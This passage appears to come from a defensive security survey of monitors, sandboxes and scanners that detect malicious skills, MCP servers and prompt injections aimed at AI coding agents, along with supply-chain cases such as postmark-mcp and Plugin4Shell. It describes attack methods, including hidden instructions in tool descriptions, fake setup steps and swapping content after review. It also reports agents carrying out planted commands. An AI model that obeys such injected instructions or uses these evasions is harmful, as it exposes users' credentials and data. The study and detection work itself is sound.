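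Detectors trained on agent sessions did much better. King and colleagues recorded each session's system calls, along with the list of tools, the user's request and the agent's full record, which they call application evidence. The attacks included altered versions of 31 real MCP servers and malicious instructions in files, web pages and the agent's memory. The researchers then compared ten detectors that used one or both kinds of evidence.

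The measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious session a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the ten detectors' average score for five of the twelve attack types. In this test, the training data included other examples of each type.

| Attack | Application evidence | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
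| Secretly copying credentials to a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Instructions hidden in tool descriptions | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Malicious text in retrieved documents | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Secret copying is nearly invisible in the application evidence because the tool's code does it without telling the agent. Malicious text in a document does show up there because it changes what the agent writes, but the agent still opens files and makes connections much as usual. Using both kinds of evidence gave the best result for eleven of the twelve types, and the exception was a near tie.

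King and colleagues also tested detectors on whole families of attack that were left out of training. XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 with both kinds of evidence. A small Llama model that they trained on summaries of system calls scored highest, at 0.922.

That 0.922 probably overstates what the model would achieve elsewhere. The summaries included actual network addresses and temporary file names, some of which reflect how the researchers built their attacks. When the researchers masked most of these details and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759. Masking also removes information that a real monitor could legitimately use, so a fair figure may lie between the two.

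The definition of an attack also raises the monitors' scores. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the recorded evidence contained a specific sign that the attack had taken effect, so sessions in which the agent never used the poisoned material counted as negatives. That is reasonable for monitors of behaviour, but the scores do not measure how well they find a malicious tool that has done nothing yet. When the researchers counted those dormant sessions as malicious, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18.

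On the altered MCP servers, they compared their detectors with Cisco's MCP Scanner, which they used only to check tool descriptions against its text patterns. The scanner caught 15.9% of the attacks and flagged 16.3% of the other sessions. XGBoost, using both kinds of evidence, caught 92.2% and flagged 3.8%. Of the 82 malicious alterations, 52 left the tool descriptions unchanged, so the scanner could not detect them. XGBoost had trained on attacks of the same types.

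### Tracing an action back to the agent

A system-call monitor can record that a program opened a password file, but detecting an attack also requires knowing why, because the same action may be part of the user's task. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines system calls with the agent's messages to its model. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. It copies the messages just before the agent encrypts them or just after it decrypts them, so it needs no proxy.

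AgentSight then links actions to messages by checking whether the agent's process started the program, whether the action came within half a second of a reply from the model, and whether the two contain the same file name, address or command. A second language model searches the combined record for actions that don't fit the task. In one demonstration, a web page contained instructions for a coding agent to send out a file of user accounts as part of building a program. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the theft. Monitoring slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

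This approach fails when an attack is delayed. Suppose an agent installs a task that runs every hour and gives an attacker remote access. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler, not the agent, starts the task, long after the model's reply. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to any program the agent starts, any file that program writes, and any other program that later opens the file. This is taint tracking, except that the label identifies the origin of an action instead of marking data as sensitive.

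AgentLoupe traced the hourly task back to the exchange that created it. It also linked a session in which one agent wrote a malicious instruction to a settings file with a later session in which another agent followed it. The project-init skill described earlier also delayed its attack, by changing an agent's settings so that later sessions would run the attacker's code. AgentLoupe slowed three programming tasks by between 4.5% and 8%.

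Neither system has a measured detection rate. The evidence for both comes from a few demonstrations, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not counted missed or mistaken links. Labels could also spread to so many files and programs that they no longer narrow down the cause.

### The agent's record of tool calls

The agent's record is the easiest evidence to collect, since many agent programs already keep one, but its value depends on how much it contains. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that received only basic facts, such as tool names and reply lengths, with detectors that received the text of the calls and replies. On the main set of 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions, the text raised one type of detector's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.917. XGBoost reached 0.975 with the same text.

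Most of these attacks changed both a tool's input and its output, and the first detector caught 87% of that group. It caught only 37% of the attacks that changed the input alone, for example by replacing a file path. A changed path is hard to detect because legitimate requests also vary. On a second set of sessions, with fewer calls and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

Zavrak also found that a common way of testing such detectors inflates their scores. Researchers often split sessions at random into training and test sets, so the same task appears in both. A detector can then learn which tools go with which task instead of what an attack looks like. The score from basic facts alone was 0.898 with a random split, but 0.640 when no task appeared in both sets.

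Even the stricter scores may be too high. The benign sessions came from eight language models, but the attacked ones all came from one. A detector that reads the text could have learned to recognise that model's writing style, as Zavrak acknowledges. The method also needs the complete session record, so it can support an investigation but cannot stop an attack in progress.

*VIGIL* (2026) turns a skill's description of how it should behave into formal rules, then uses a logic solver to check the record of the agent's actions against them. When a run breaks a rule, VIGIL identifies where. This method needs no examples of attacks, but it would miss a harmful action that no rule forbids.

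### Moving a monitor to another model

A monitor trained on one agent may fail on another, because language models differ in how they work through the same task. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) measured this with 1,198 records from agents running on six models. Half the records contained an attack, through either malicious examples given to the agent or tools that secretly copied data before returning normal results. The detectors used 51 features of each record, such as the time each step took, the order of the tools and the amount of data.

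Detectors were 92.7% accurate on records from the model they had trained on, but 49.2% accurate on records from the other five models, which is no better than guessing. Sanna attributes the failure mainly to timing, which varied greatly between models, while the order of steps was more stable. Some of the timing variation may come from the companies' servers, since each model ran on different equipment.

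A detector trained on records from all six models, and given the name of the model that produced each record, was 90.6% accurate. A detector trained on the same data without the names reached 89.8%, so most of the improvement came from the wider training data. A majority vote among the six original detectors was only 62.8% accurate, because most of them were unreliable on any given record.

These attacks may have been easier to detect than real ones, because Sanna kept only attacks that visibly changed at least two of the measured features and assumed that attackers would not try to imitate normal behaviour. Even so, at the detector's average error rates, an organisation with 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them compromised, would catch about 93 of those 100 and have to investigate about 700 false alarms.

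System-call monitors have a similar problem. King and colleagues recorded 592 more sessions with a different language model and a different agent program, then tested detectors trained only on the original recordings. The attacks were of types included in the training data. XGBoost scored 0.842 and the small Llama model 0.849, but a third detector, TabPFN, scored only 0.662. The researchers traced its failure largely to one feature, the number of files in the temporary folder. Claude Code had used that folder in every original session, but the new program didn't use it in 57% of the new ones.

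## What does running a tool in a sandbox reveal?

Sandbox execution means running a tool in an isolated environment and recording its effects before trusting it with real data. Testers use much the same evidence as live monitors, but they can also plant false secrets, choose the agent's task and let an attack finish without harming anyone. A sandbox test can produce much stronger evidence than reading the tool's files, provided the attack happens during the test.

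### Why the sandbox needs an agent

Security companies have long tested software packages by installing them in a sandbox and starting their programs. That isn't enough for a skill, because its written instructions often determine which script runs and on what data. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill for working with PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script after editing a presentation, and the script uploads the file to an outside server. A tester who started the script without giving it a file name would see only a message explaining how to use it. An agent that followed the steps for creating a new presentation would probably never run the script.

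Zhao and colleagues' sandbox therefore contains an agent that loads the skill as a user's agent would. A content scanner first identifies a suspicious path, such as one from a login key to an outside address. The researchers then give the agent an ordinary request that should trigger this path, without mentioning an attack. They also plant fake credentials with values unique to that run. If one of these values turns up in an outgoing request, they know which skill leaked it.

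A test confirms the finding if the predicted harm occurs. It refutes the finding if the agent demonstrably reached the suspicious operation under complete monitoring and no harm followed. The test is inconclusive if the agent refused, never reached the operation or ran out of time, or if the monitoring was incomplete. Zhao and colleagues don't treat a failure to reproduce an attack as evidence that the skill is safe.

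They used this procedure on 2,473 skills that their scanner had flagged as suspicious, out of 66,157 on ClawHub. After reviewing the code and the sandbox evidence by hand, they confirmed 627 as malicious, 88% of them from two accounts. The sandbox evidence only supported these decisions, so the count doesn't measure the sandbox's accuracy.

*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a similar commercial sandbox, Permiso Security's SandyClaw. SandyClaw records the model's actions, network requests, file writes and attempts to read environment variables, and decrypts web traffic to look for stolen data. It then applies several sets of detection rules and an LLM judge to the recording.

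### How SkillDetonate follows a secret

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied taint tracking to skills in a sandbox called SkillDetonate, which runs the open-source coding agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The verdict depends on file, process and network activity, not on the agent's own assessment of the skill.

SkillDetonate controls every file that programs in the sandbox can open. The skill's own files work normally. A program that opens a file in a listed sensitive location, such as the folder for login keys, receives a marker like "#data1" instead of the contents. Other files outside the skill's folder appear not to exist. No real secret is at risk, and each marker identifies the file it came from.

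SkillDetonate then follows the marked data in three places:

- *Between files and processes.* When a process reads marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file that the process later writes. It follows the reads and writes themselves, so it doesn't lose track of data that a program compresses or encrypts.
- *Within one process.* It tracks marked values that a program encodes and sends directly, without saving them to a file.
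- *Through the model's context.* Ordinary taint tracking can't follow data through a language model. But the model sees only the marker, so if "#data1" appears in a command the model writes, the data must have come from the sensitive file. This works as long as the model repeats the marker in a recognisable form.

A skill can also create new instructions while it runs, and an agent that never reads them won't carry out any attack they describe. SkillDetonate watches the skill's folder for new instruction files. When one appears, it gives the text to the same agent to carry out as if it were part of the original skill.

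Two rules determine the verdict. The confidentiality rule allows data from a sensitive file to reach an outside address only if that address is on an approved list. The integrity rule allows the skill to cause changes only in approved folders, and forbids it to install, download or run a program from an untrusted source.

The forecast skill described earlier, whose script steals the agent's settings file, shows how the parts work together. Suppose the script saves the stolen data in a compressed report, which a second program sends:

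1. The agent loads the skill and runs the script, as the instructions require.
2. The script opens the settings file. This file is on the sensitive list, so the script receives "#data1" instead of the user's access keys.
3. The script compresses the marker into a usage report and saves it in the skill's folder. SkillDetonate marks the report, because the process that wrote it had read the settings file.
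4. The second program opens the report and sends it to an outside address. The address isn't on the approved list, so SkillDetonate reports a breach of confidentiality.

If the instructions told the agent to send the settings itself, there might be no script to follow. The agent would read "#data1" and put it in a web request, where SkillDetonate could recognise it.

The result depends on the two lists. If the settings file were missing from the sensitive list, the script would find no file, the theft would fail and the skill could pass. As with data-flow scanners, a legitimate skill that sends an access key to the service that issued it would raise a false alarm, unless someone had approved that service's address. The markers stand in only for files, so to catch a skill that takes keys from environment variables, a tester would also need to plant false values there, as Zhao and colleagues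 do.

### What SkillDetonate caught

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a synthetic benchmark of skills with malicious instructions added, and on real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub. They compared it with Cisco's Skill Scanner and with simply asking the same OpenCode agent whether each skill was malicious. The table gives the results for skills in their original form.

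| Detector | Recall on 150 synthetic skills | Recall on 622 real skills | False positive rate on synthetic benign skills | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| Agent asked for a verdict | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |

The paper also gives averages that include altered versions of the skills. SkillDetonate's average recall on the synthetic benchmark is 96.7% over the original skills and two altered versions, and 94.8% with a third altered version included. Its average false positive rate is 2.0%, and its average recall on the real skills is 87.3%.

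Cisco's scanner caught more of the real malicious skills in their original form than SkillDetonate did. Most of these skills use the fake-prerequisite method, which content scanners are well suited to catching. Disguising the skills, partly with changes tuned against Cisco's scanner, cut that scanner's recall from 98.6% to about 10%, while SkillDetonate's recall stayed near 87%. The paper labels Cisco's scanner static, but it evidently used a language model, since it consumed about 5,600 tokens per skill.

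The 87.6% recall on real skills covers only the 622 of 703 available skills whose harm Ji and colleagues could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. They call this a lower bound on recall because the other 81 failed for engineering reasons. But a marketplace would have to check those skills too, and counting all 81 as misses would reduce recall to about 78%.

The false positive rate is based on even less evidence. The paper's numbers imply that SkillDetonate raised three false alarms in 150 tests, which covered only 50 different benign skills in three versions each. All 50 skills came from the synthetic benchmark. Popular real skills, which set off many false alarms in content scanners, could also break SkillDetonate's rules more often than the synthetic ones did.

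Ji and colleagues then removed two parts of SkillDetonate in turn to see what each contributed. Without taint tracking, average recall on the synthetic benchmark barely changed, from 96.7% to 95.8%, but the false positive rate rose from 2% to 16%. SkillDetonate could no longer distinguish a skill that used both a sensitive file and the network from one that sent the file's contents over the network.

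Without the step that carries out new instructions, recall fell from 95.3% to 30.0% on skills whose malicious instructions appear only at run time, but hardly changed on other skills. This step is therefore essential for catching attacks that unfold in stages, while taint tracking mainly prevents false alarms.

SkillDetonate used about 14,100 tokens per skill, two and a half times as many as the scanner. At 153 seconds per skill, one sandbox would need about 119 days to run the 67,453 ClawHub skills that Koc and colleagues compared. A marketplace could run many sandboxes at once, or first use a method that needs less computation to select which skills to run. Liu and colleagues took the second approach, which let them process their 98,380 skills in about 72 hours.

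### Why a sandbox misses attacks

Ji and colleagues investigated every real malicious skill that SkillDetonate missed. Most often, the agent had read the malicious instruction but not carried it out. In other cases, the skill needed something that the sandbox lacked, such as a working attacker server, an access key or an account with an outside service. A few runs exceeded the 900-second limit.

The first cause depends heavily on the agent. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, generated 2,826 skills that presented a harmful command as a required setup step. They placed each skill in a code repository and asked two coding agents to build a simple web app there. Gemini CLI ran the command, or announced that it would, in about 96% of runs, compared with 72% to 74% for Qwen Code. For commands that send data out, the rates were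 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 38.5% for Qwen Code. A sandbox that used Qwen Code could therefore miss much of the data theft that a Gemini CLI user would be exposed to.

These rates measure willingness more than completed harm, because a run counted as a success even if the agent only said it would execute the command. Few of the failures were due to caution. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2% of all runs, and more often they overlooked the command or mentioned it without committing to execute it.

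An agent that is safer for users can thus be worse for testing, because it doesn't carry out the attack that the tester needs to observe. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent for testing that follows every instruction in a skill, including both branches of each "if". They also suggest imitating outside services and repeating the test with different requests. The paper doesn't measure how many of the missed attacks these changes would detect.

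Longer or repeated sessions would also help detect attacks that have more than one stage. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of their unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks that saved harmful content in one session and ran it in a later one. If that rate holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 78 skills were malicious in addition to the 157 confirmed. Single-session testing would then have missed about a third of the malicious skills, and more if any of the triggers that didn't fire were harmful.

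Some code never runs in a sandbox. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a group of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's settings. None of the skills' other files mentioned the script, so the agent in their sandbox had no reason to start it, though a content scanner could still read it.

Their study also shows how much static analysis and sandbox tests can disagree. The researchers ran all but three of 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub, without screening for suspicious ones first. Static analysis by a language model flagged 303 skills as threats, and a second model that read the sandbox recordings flagged 44. Only 11 skills were in both groups.

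This comparison can't show which method was more accurate, because the researchers had no independent labels. Several of them also work for the company that makes the scanner. The sandbox tests reported only three kinds of threat, and two of those were already known to cause false alarms. Each session tested only a small part of what a skill could do, so the sandbox unsurprisingly missed many of the threats that static analysis reported.

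Pandey and colleagues also found it hard to separate a skill's behaviour from the agent's. They estimate from the skills' contents that half could run shell commands, but they recorded such commands for only 518 skills, about one in twelve. Even those commands may have come mostly from the agent, because in the smaller group of skills that also had control runs, shell commands and reads of environment variables appeared in every control run. Before counting such actions as evidence against a skill, a tester needs to know whether the agent also performs them without it.

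Sandbox testing would catch many of the attacks it now misses if it used better agents, more sessions and more realistic services. It could still miss a skill that detects the sandbox and runs harmlessly there, or one that waits for a condition too rare to occur during testing.

### Attacks on the agent's reasoning

A sandbox can run an attack in full and still record nothing unusual if the attack changes only what the agent says or recommends. One example is the skill that made an agent report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. Because such attacks leave no system calls to match, Guo and colleagues relied on an LLM judge to confirm them when they built MalSkillBench.

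They confirmed 94.5% of the code attacks they generated and 91.9% of the mixed ones, but only 75.8% of the text attacks. Among the text attacks, they confirmed 88.2% of those that told the agent to do something on the computer, such as stealing a file. The share was 72.0% for attacks on the agent's role, goals, rules or answers, and lowest, at 63.3%, for instructions to ignore earlier instructions.

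An unconfirmed attack may have failed, so these percentages don't measure the judge's recall. The judge's median confidence score for the text attacks it accepted was 0.97, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers had set 0.7 as the minimum score for acceptance.

SkillDetonate's rules cover the movement of sensitive data, changes to files and untrusted programs, but not biased answers. Ji and colleagues also limited their real test set to skills with effects visible in system calls, so the 87% recall doesn't apply to attacks on reasoning.

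Some of these attacks do harm only after the test has ended. *Trust Me, Import This* concerns skills that lead a coding agent to recommend software packages chosen by an attacker. The recommendation appears in the agent's answer, but the damage may come only when a developer installs the package. The recording might contain no harmful action, so a tester would have to judge whether the recommendation was reasonable.

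### Giving sandbox evidence to an LLM judge

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, combined static analysis, a sandbox and a group of language models that reviews the evidence from both. The static analysis checks a skill's files against 58,674 rules, which the researchers took from existing collections after removing duplicates and unusable rules. A match doesn't decide the verdict, because most of the rules were written for malware in general, not for skills.

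In the sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8 tries the skill for up to 300 seconds while the sandbox records system calls, network traffic and changes to files. Claude's own instructions forbid it to use real credentials, send out private data or run unknown programs from the internet. When the skill contains a dangerous instruction, Claude skips that step and records the instruction and the reason for skipping it. This partly solves the problem of agents that don't carry out malicious instructions, because a refused instruction still counts as evidence.

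A refusal can be misleading, however, if the model misunderstood the skill. The researchers therefore check whether the dangerous instruction appears in the skill's files. They score each suspicious pattern 40, 70 or 100 for low, medium or high severity, then multiply that score by a factor that reflects the quality of the evidence. The factor is 1.00 for an action that took place, 0.85 for a clearly dangerous instruction that Claude found in the skill and blocked, and 0.45 for a remark with no source in the skill's files. Scores for such remarks can't exceed 25.

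The combined score is S = min(100, e₁ + 0.1(e₂ + … + eₙ) + B), where e₁ is the highest individual score, e₂ to eₙ are the others, and B is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent pieces of evidence. A combined score of 35 or more indicates malware.

Suppose a skill tells the agent to upload the user's login keys, and Claude refuses. This high-severity pattern scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. A second pattern with a score of 49 adds 4.9, for a total of 89.9 before any bonus. If Claude had only remarked that the skill might steal keys, with nothing in the files to support it, the pattern would score 100 × 0.45 = 45, capped at 25, which is below the threshold. The researchers didn't test how much these weights affect their results.

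In the last stage, one model plans the investigation, smaller models examine particular questions, and another gives the verdict. The models can repeat this up to three times before passing an unclear case to a person, though no skill in the test had to be passed on. The table shows how well the models classified 80 malicious and 60 benign skills when given different evidence. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the published counts.

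| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Files and static findings | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Files and sandbox evidence | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Files and both kinds of evidence | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sandbox evidence improved the results most. Static findings alone made the models much less likely to call a skill malicious, but they helped when the models also had sandbox evidence. With both, the system caught five more malicious skills and raised no additional false alarms.

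Part of the gain may come from Claude's judgement rather than from observed behaviour. A different model, Qwen3.5 122B, gave the final verdict, but it could see in the sandbox record what Claude had considered too dangerous to run. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to give the same models Claude's opinion of the skill's text without running the skill.

On the same test, Cisco's scanner with an LLM judge also caught 68 malicious skills, but it flagged 40 of the 60 benign ones. That judge was Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, so the difference doesn't show how much the sandbox contributed. Without a judge, Cisco's scanner caught 73 malicious skills and flagged 33 benign ones.

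The test is small, so five false alarms among 60 skills are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 18%. The researchers ran each skill in the sandbox only once and didn't test attackers who adapt to the system. They removed exact copies before dividing the skills between development and testing, but near-copies may remain. This matters because about half of the malicious skills came from MalSkillBench, whose real samples are mostly from two accounts. Some apparent false alarms could be correct, since many of the benign skills came from a public list that nobody had checked for malware.

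Better evidence from a sandbox doesn't guarantee a better verdict, as one false alarm shows. A skill called research-lookup told users to install a company's program with a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. The skill also sent an access key to the service that needed it. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, below the threshold of 35, and one finding in the final report labelled the installation harmless. But another finding labelled the command an attack, and the system classified the skill as malware with a score of 92.

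## What happens when a tool changes after it has been checked?

A scan or a sandbox test covers one version of a tool at one time. Its verdict applies to the version an agent later runs only if the two versions are identical and fetch identical content while running. An attacker can therefore submit a harmless tool, wait for people to approve and install it, and then change it.

The weather tool from earlier sections could turn malicious in three ways. Its publisher could release an update that also copies the password file. Without changing the tool itself, the publisher could rewrite a web page or settings file that the tool loads before each forecast. If the tool runs on the publisher's server, the publisher could change the code there.

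An update to a tool installs new files that a scanner can read. Rewriting remote content doesn't change the installed files, but a user can fetch the page again and compare it with an earlier copy. When a remote server's code changes, users have no copies of the code to compare.

### Trusted tools that turned malicious

postmark-mcp was an MCP server for sending email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi reports that the publisher released 15 clean versions on npm. In version 1.0.16, he added one line of code that sent a blind copy (BCC) of every email to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. A public register of malicious packages listed it nine days later, in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

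The package impersonated Postmark. Postmark's *Security Alert* says that the company had no involvement and had never published its own MCP server on npm. The publisher had copied the code of Postmark's genuine project from GitHub. When Koi asked him for an explanation, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Installed copies were not removed and kept forwarding emails.

Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, each by an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but only the download figure was counted. ThaiCERT reports a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the removal, so the weekly rate cannot have been that high for long.

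A larger case came to light in August 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who cloned Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with its skills. The clones appeared on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July with the same content as the originals. On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository. The skills themselves became malicious on 11 July, when the attacker added an installation guide with instructions for agents to download and run a credential-stealing program. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred agents to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing.

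By 2 August, the marketplace's counters for these skills added up to more than 1.7 million installs. This total is not a count of victims, because the counters don't identify unique users, one person may have installed several of the skills, and some installs date from before 11 July. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. TechRadar points out that people who had already installed them still had to delete them by hand.

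The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI. Researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within one hour, but the skills stayed on the marketplace for 22 days after they turned malicious. The packages and the skills used similar credential-stealing code, so the difference probably reflects how closely people watch each registry more than how well the attacker hid the malware.

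### AIR's experiment with a rewritten page

The Hacker News (2026) describes the demonstration mentioned earlier, in which the security company AIR used a skill that pointed to a page the skill's author could rewrite. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It told the agent to install the necessary software by following documentation at an outside address that AIR controlled. At first, this address led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, along with those used by skills.sh, passed the skill.

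AIR then made the skill look popular. The maintainers of a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. No one else has confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace at the time. The method is better established, because Hoppe (2026) examined the traces on GitHub in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* and found no malicious line in the file that the collection's maintainers had reviewed. The file was still online in September 2026.

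Hoppe also observes that an honest author would write much the same installation steps for new software that changes often. The only clue was the address, which contained the name of Google's product but did not belong to Google. A scanner that checked who owned the linked site could have raised a warning before AIR changed anything. The scanner would have had no such clue if the attacker had taken over a site that belonged to the product's maker.

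### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces for coding agents try to prevent unwanted updates by pinning plugins. Developers usually store code in Git, which gives each saved version a 40-character hash. The marketplace lists the hash of the version it reviewed, and the agent should install only that version.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked which code they had received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up versions to supply different code. The agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

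The attacker first needed control of the repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, according to Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, so a malicious version could then replace an installed, harmless plugin without the user doing anything. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents" is its own estimate of how many were exposed, not how many were attacked.

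AIR informed the four companies in June 2026 and published its findings on 17 September. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages in late September:

- Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June. The release notes don't mention the fix.
- OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly.
- Microsoft had no reported fix for GitHub Copilot.
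- Google told AIR that it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it was retiring.

The fix is short. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agent has to compare the code it received with the pin and stop if they differ. AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent fetches the code.

Many plugins are not pinned to a particular version. Red Hat Developer (2026) describes Claude Code plugin updates with neither a pinned version nor a hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment.

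### What each remedy covers and costs

Most remedies work on files that the user has installed. They therefore do much better against new versions than against changes elsewhere.

| Remedy | New version | Altered remote content | Changed code on a remote server | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a content hash | Yes, if the agent verifies it | No | No | Delays urgent fixes |
| Checking the hash before each run | Yes, including later edits to installed files | No | No | False alarms when a tool changes its own files |
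| Signed releases | Only if the attacker lacks the publisher's key | No | No | Publishers must protect their keys |
| Scanning the difference between versions | Yes, if the change looks suspicious | Only if someone saves and compares copies | No | Every release needs a check |
| Renewed approval | Yes, if the user understands the change | No | No | Frequent interruptions |
| Banning remote instructions | No | Yes | No | Tools cannot rely on live documentation |

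A user or marketplace pins a tool by recording a hash of the approved files, and the agent runs the tool only if its current files have the same hash. Checking the hash at installation would have prevented Plugin4Shell. Repeating the check before each run also detects changes that another program makes to the files later.

The hash has to cover everything that runs. In the litellm attack, a package that the company's own MCP server depended on had changed, but the server itself had not. The first malicious code in the Paperclip clones was outside the skill files, so a hash of those files alone would still have matched. Red Hat Developer describes how a skill can invoke a command that calls a script that contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to the original installation.

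Pinning delays good updates as well as bad ones. If a pinned tool has a serious flaw, its users stay exposed until someone approves the fixed version. A pin also keeps a malicious version running if someone approved that version. A marketplace therefore needs a way to withdraw approval from tools that people have already installed.

As a possible compromise, the agent could wait to accept a new version until it has been public for some time. A one-day wait would probably have protected users from the two malicious PyPI packages, but not from postmark-mcp, which took nine days to reach the public register, or from the Paperclip clones. Urgent fixes would need an exception, which attackers could try to exploit by passing off a malicious update as urgent.

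A publisher signs each release with a private key, and the agent checks the signature with the matching public key. This check can stop an attacker who has stolen a registry password but not the signing key. It would not have stopped the publisher of postmark-mcp, who could have signed the malicious version himself.

As in the litellm attack, one of the PyPI packages in the Zenity case didn't match its public source code. The attacker made harmless code public, but an automated process published a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. A user could discover this only by rebuilding the package from its source or comparing the package with the source.

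Asking a person to accept each update helps only if the request describes what has changed. A notice that version 1.0.16 was available would not have helped a postmark-mcp user, who would probably have rejected the update if told that the tool now copied every email to a fixed address. An agent program could reduce interruptions by asking only when a tool needs new permissions, but it would not have asked about the malicious postmark-mcp update, because the tool already had permission to send email and needed no others.

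For remote servers, an agent program can save the tool descriptions it receives and ask for approval again if they change. This would reveal a newly poisoned description but not new code behind an unchanged one.

Banning remote instructions directly addresses AIR's experiment. Anthropic warns in its documentation, as The Hacker News notes, that skills which fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after review. Monperrus (2026) points out in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* that developers have long recognised the danger of downloading a script and running it immediately.

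Honest authors would lose a convenient way to keep instructions current. They could copy the documentation into the skill's folder, where a hash would cover it, but would then have to release a new version whenever it changed. The ban is also hard to enforce, because coding agents routinely read web pages. An agent program can block downloaded code from running more easily than it can stop a page from influencing the model. Such a block would have stopped AIR's script but not the money-radar skill, which fetched a list of products to recommend.

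### Testing both families of detector on postmark-mcp

The postmark-mcp attack is a hard test for content scanners and behavioural monitors alike, because the harmful act closely resembles the tool's normal work.

A content scanner that reads only tool descriptions would find nothing new to flag in version 1.0.16, since Koi found that the publisher's only change was the added line of code. Data-flow analysis of the code would find a path from the user's message to the network, but every email tool has one. A rule that flags email addresses written into code might catch the change, but it would also flag legitimate programs that contain a support address. An LLM judge would have a better chance if it detected that the documentation didn't mention a hidden copy.

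Comparing versions makes the judge's task much easier, because the comparison contains only line 231 and the judge doesn't have to find it in a long file. The line also looks more suspicious there, since the update does nothing except add a recipient the user did not choose to every email. Koi says its own product flagged the package because of such a change between versions. Koi gives no false positive rate, so it is unclear how many legitimate updates the product also flags.

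The comparison requires a clean version. Someone who first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 could still have compared it with the earlier releases, or with the genuine Postmark code that the publisher had copied. A tool that is original and malicious from the start has no clean version. A reviewer could also overlook one harmful line in an update with thousands of ordinary changes.

A behavioural monitor that checks only which servers a tool contacts may find nothing unusual. The tool sends email through Postmark's service, and the hidden recipient can be one more field in the same request. Postmark then delivers the copy from its own servers, so the user's computer may never connect to the attacker's domain. NopalCyber recommends watching for lookups of that domain but acknowledges that the data left mainly through email. Monitoring system calls would not reveal the extra recipient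 either, because the tool opens the same connection with or without it.

A monitor that decrypts traffic, as ShieldNet does, could read the additional address, but it would also need a way to detect that the user had not asked for it. It could compare the recipients in the tool's outgoing request with those the agent passed to the tool, and warn about any address that appears only in the outgoing request. This check needs no earlier version of the tool and no list of known attacks, but someone would have to write it specifically for email tools. It would also raise false alarms in companies that deliberately copy every message to an archive.

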